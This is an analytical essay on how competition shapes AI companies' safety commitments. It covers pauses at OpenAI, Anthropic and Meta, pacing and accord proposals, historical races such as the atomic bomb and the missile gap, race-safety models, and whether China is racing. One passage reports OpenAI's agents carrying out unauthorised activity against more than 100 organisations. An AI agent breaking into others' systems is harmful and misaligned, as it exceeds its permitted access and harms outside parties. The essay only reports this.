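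Competition could have influenced when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The launch came eight days after Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Eight days is far too short to build a model, so Anthropic's launch could have affected the release date but not the decision to build GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives an ordinary commercial reason for the release: better results on demanding work with less output. A finished model that had passed the company's checks would probably have come out in November anyway.

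The release of a more capable replacement shows that dropping GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's plans but did not change them. The replacement was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI increased its monitoring in response but did not treat the threshold as a reason to wait.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments. In February it had dropped its general pledge to pause, so these steps suggest that it was still willing to stop without one. But stopping one kind of training for a few weeks is much easier than halting work on a model for as long as its safeguards are inadequate, which the old pledge could have required.

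Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 15 September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest model, 27 days after his statement. Little else is known about the delay, so it could also have had an ordinary technical cause.

Three companies announced some form of restraint within a month. This resembles the copying in the laboratory experiment, but OpenAI and Anthropic had each discovered similar incidents of their own and would probably have reacted in similar ways without watching each other. What each company did may still have made it easier for the other, because a pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its main rival has just announced one.

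### Attempts to change the incentives

A company that fears losing its position by slowing down needs some assurance that others will slow down too. During the summer, employees of leading AI companies called for slower development in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Siegler mentions two other ideas from the same period: a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models from the whole industry. Other AI leaders endorsed Hassabis's proposal. As of mid-August, there was no formal agreement to slow down.

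Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the employees' theme on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trailed both Anthropic and OpenAI, posted "Dario is right".

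The first step would make it harder for a company to speed up in secret, and secret speedups can undermine a shared pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would also make an agreement on speed easier to check, but it wouldn't slow any company by itself, because the companies would still have to reach that agreement.

By December there had been some progress on the first step, since METR had studied Anthropic from the inside. METR and Redwood Research had also reviewed OpenAI, but that was a pilot from earlier in the year and may have had nothing to do with Amodei's essay. Anthropic also cut a lot from METR's published findings, and an evaluator can't give a rival full assurance if its report first goes through the company it evaluated.

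There is little sign of the second step. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay, OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released three large models in the autumn. In late November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits on development, but no developer had agreed to a first limit. He admitted that the figures in his OpenAI essay would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

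The most formal result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, as Gan describes, but sets no penalties or limits on the speed of development. For that reason, his model predicts that the accord won't slow the race.

An audit could affect a company's speed if a bad result had consequences. The AI Futures Project has described a stricter arrangement in which independent assessors estimate the risk each company is creating and the government caps it. In its worked example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are the forecasters' untested judgements. Unlike under the accord, every company over the cap would have to stop, so none would lose its place merely by complying.

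### Does pacing protect the leaders?

The most common objection to these proposals is that they come from the companies with the most to lose from new competitors, and that Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep those competitors out. A company with $132 billion in cash can easily afford to follow rules on monitoring, security and audits, but a small developer can't. Adding 20% to the computing bill might only slightly reduce a large company's profits but could use up all the money a small one has left for research.

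A rule that caps capability helps rivals who are behind, at least up to the cap, while a rule that caps the speed of progress preserves the existing order. Of the two hypothetical companies from earlier, Alder scores 70 and gains one point a month, while Cedar scores 60 and gains 2.5. If neither may go beyond 75, Alder gets there after five months and Cedar after six, which ends Alder's lead. If instead neither may gain more than one point a month, Cedar slows to Alder's pace and can never catch up.

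Pachocki's proposal is mainly of the first kind. It would let competitors catch up while OpenAI waited at the limit, so it would be a strange way to protect OpenAI's position unless the company expected to be the first to meet the safety milestone that would let it move on. Amodei's call for coordination on pace could turn out to be of either kind.

The companies' reactions don't fully match their interests either. If pacing simply protected the leaders, the companies behind them would probably oppose it. Zuckerberg was unenthusiastic, as the critics would predict, but Musk was in favour. His support may have required little of him, since he endorsed an essay without committing xAI to anything. Developers outside the accord, including all the Chinese companies, would remain free to catch up, so an agreement would give its signatories only limited protection from competition.

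The critics are right that a company could support pacing out of self-interest, but the danger can still be real, since a leader can profit from a rule that the public also needs. That self-interest is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rule, and for making its costs depend on how capable a developer's models are, so that small companies with weaker models don't pay for safeguards they don't need.

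### How much competition explains

The evidence is clearest about what companies promise. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 policy both made safeguards depend on what rivals do, and both companies explained this openly. Competition probably weakened those commitments, but we can't tell how much safer the companies' models would have been without it.

There is less evidence about how companies behave. The report that OpenAI shortened its testing is credible but relies on anonymous sources, and better tools may partly explain the change. Companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work while they were close rivals, and OpenAI dropped a flagship product. But competition may also have encouraged this restraint, since businesses are unlikely to trust important work to a company whose agents break into other people's systems. OpenAI has had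 to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

All these pauses were short and followed incidents, although OpenAI's August pause also responded to early evidence of what Astra might be able to do. No company has yet stopped for months because of a danger that was only predicted, or stayed paused while a rival moved clearly ahead. The evidence so far supports competition as one cause of weaker promises and probably of some hurried testing, but it doesn't show whether a company would put safety first if that meant losing the lead.

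## What happens when rivals misjudge who is ahead

Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead, so misjudging that lead could change whether it pauses. Governments have the same problem, often with less information. A country that wrongly thinks a rival is close may take risks to beat a rival that isn't racing, and its haste can then lead the rival to start. Mistakes of this kind helped drive the development of the first atomic bomb and the American missile build-up of the late 1950s.

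### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following summer Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. These facts were good evidence of talent and interest, but they didn't show that Germany had a serious bomb programme. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies didn't know this and kept assuming that Germany was working as hard as they were.

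To find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, the Allies sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind their advancing armies. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, recounts in *Alsos* (1947) how papers seized in Strasbourg in November 1944 convinced him that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. German scientists had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

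Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the American project when he learned that Germany wasn't building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that uncertainty about German progress was part of the reason the project put speed ahead of safety. Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but some of its members worried until the test was over. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

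In 1939, it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear can't explain the Manhattan Project's pace after November 1944, when Allied investigators found evidence that Germany was not close to building one. By then, the war against Japan and the project's own momentum must have mattered more.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959.

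Sputnik proved that the Soviets could build a long-range rocket, but not that they were building many. Khrushchev bluffed that they were, hoping the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so anyone who believed the missiles existed could argue that they were in the areas not yet photographed. The Air Force also stood to gain if the Soviets were thought to be ahead, because it would operate most of the missiles that the United States would build in response.

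Satellite photographs corrected the mistake, and the United States turned out to be ahead. The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an even lower figure of four Soviet missiles, against 40 American ones.

By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. It built nearly all of them after learning that it had misjudged who was ahead, so the mistake can explain why the build-up began in such a hurry but not why it became so large.

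### Does better information make a race safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each competitor gives up some safety to gain speed and the best performer always wins. Here there are two states, and luck also matters. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. A state gains little by cutting safety when m is low, so the danger generally rises with m.

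Telling states about each other's capabilities has two effects. States that are far apart can relax, while states that are nearly level may cut corners to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when luck matters a lot, but that secrecy can be safer in a decisive race between bitter enemies. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the switch comes when m is about 6. (The two are very close in this example at the extreme. If the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at about 49% either way.)

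The paper illustrates this with historical cases. After Sputnik revealed a close rival, President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite project that he had not treated as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are too few to test the model.

The danger is greater if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, as could happen when several companies test powerful AI systems. When enmity is 0.9 and states are equally responsible for the danger, states that don't know anyone's capability choose a safety level up to 45% lower.

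States in this model may be ignorant, but they understand the odds correctly. The missile gap was different because the Air Force was confident and wrong. The effect of such an error is easiest to see in the original model, where a leader that is d ahead chooses a safety level of d divided by the enmity. Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and the rival knows the true gap:

| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
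|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Leader | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Leader | 83% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Leader | 83% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Rival | 48% |

A leader that underestimates its lead still wins, but it needlessly raises the danger from 33% to 83%. If it overestimates its lead, the danger is 48% instead of the 83% it would be if the leader knew the truth, but the leader loses. A government that cares mostly about winning will therefore prefer to underestimate its lead, even though that error is more dangerous.

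### Is China racing?

The claim that the United States and China are racing towards general AI can mean that Chinese companies want to build it, or that the Chinese government is trying to build it first to dominate. There is much better evidence for the first interpretation.

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) have all spoken of pursuing AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and their best models trail American ones by months. But they have far less money. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Low spending could mean that a company has other aims, or that it can't get the money or the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have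 fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, getting more chips and capital could change their strategy.

Some Chinese scientists also have a different goal. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks a general system must be able to act in the physical world.

The Chinese government has real ambitions in AI, and in 2017 it set the goal of making the country a world leader by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urging officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report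 that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

But the Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries can use at once, rather than to a weapon that gives its first owner control. Transformer also reports that China is making no concerted effort to pool its computing power, as a state project on the scale of the leading American companies would require.

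Public plans are weak evidence of what a government intends. The published plans of the United States in 1943 did not mention an atomic bomb. How a government uses scarce chips is better evidence, because a large project is expensive and hard to hide. Chinese companies still publish the parameters of some of their best models, which a government hoping to keep general AI to itself would be unlikely to allow. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, although they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

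The evidence therefore supports the view that this is a commercial contest in which some Chinese companies want to build general AI. There isn't good evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project, though the government could quickly decide to start one.

### The effects of calling it a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambitions. But they warned that both the talk and a real race could make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

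Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2026 chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, where he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the actual AGI race is mostly between American companies.

Others think this plays down the competition. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the idea of a decisive finish line but says the competition with China and its risks are real. A Lowy Institute commentary describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and predicts that they will follow closely if an American company achieves superintelligence. On that view, a rival only a few months behind matters even without a secret state project.

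Both sides could be right, since a government that isn't racing can still have companies close to the frontier. They disagree most about what the United States should do now. American talk of a race may already be affecting the debate in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new US plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, but it shows how a mistaken belief that China is racing could help start a race.

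### Who gains from misstating a lead

A company may want investors to think it is far ahead and officials to think a foreign rival is about to overtake it. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official concluded it was just a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, later started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is said to manage over $1.5 billion.

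Companies also cite rivals in arguments about regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and uses the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things. The AI Now Institute calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it helps them win government support.

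Chipmakers have an interest in selling to both the United States and China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", partly because of export restrictions, then said it was "nanoseconds behind America". *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Huang may have a vested interest, but also finds that China has real advantages in electricity supply and downloads of open models.

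Officials who defend export controls need China to be dangerous enough to justify the controls but far enough behind to show that they work. Their opponents benefit from saying that China is catching up anyway. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as a reason to remove American rules. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) mentions several analysts who thought the release strengthened the case for restraining China, with measures such as export controls, instead of speeding up at home.

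The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research organisations that shaped the export controls, and its article draws on a paper its editor co-wrote.

### Correcting for the speaker's interest

An interested party may be telling the truth, so an observer should ask how likely that party would be to make the same claim if it were false, rather than simply believe the opposite. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival is close. If a lobbyist would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing the claim should raise the probability only from 50% to 53%. If an analyst with no stake would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, the same claim should raise the probability from 50% to 82%.

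The historical cases also suggest assessing a rival's ability, intention and output separately. Germany had the physicists but no serious bomb programme, and the Soviet Union had the rocket but only a few missiles. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends assessing China by tracking data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and the most important organisations and researchers. It also warns that Western observers have previously overestimated Chinese progress.

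Counting works less well for AI than it did for missiles. A satellite could photograph a launcher, but a data centre looks the same however capable the model inside is. Chips and electricity limit what a rival could have trained, while tests of its released models give a rough minimum for what it can do. Its actual capability should lie between the two, and an honest analyst would give that range along with its date and the measure used.

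Finally, a government can decide in advance what would change its mind. If it speeds up because it fears a Chinese state project, it could name signs it expects to see within two years, such as Beijing pooling the country's chips or stopping companies from publishing their best models. If those signs don't appear, it should reconsider its reason for speeding up. The United States largely failed to do this in 1944 and 1961.
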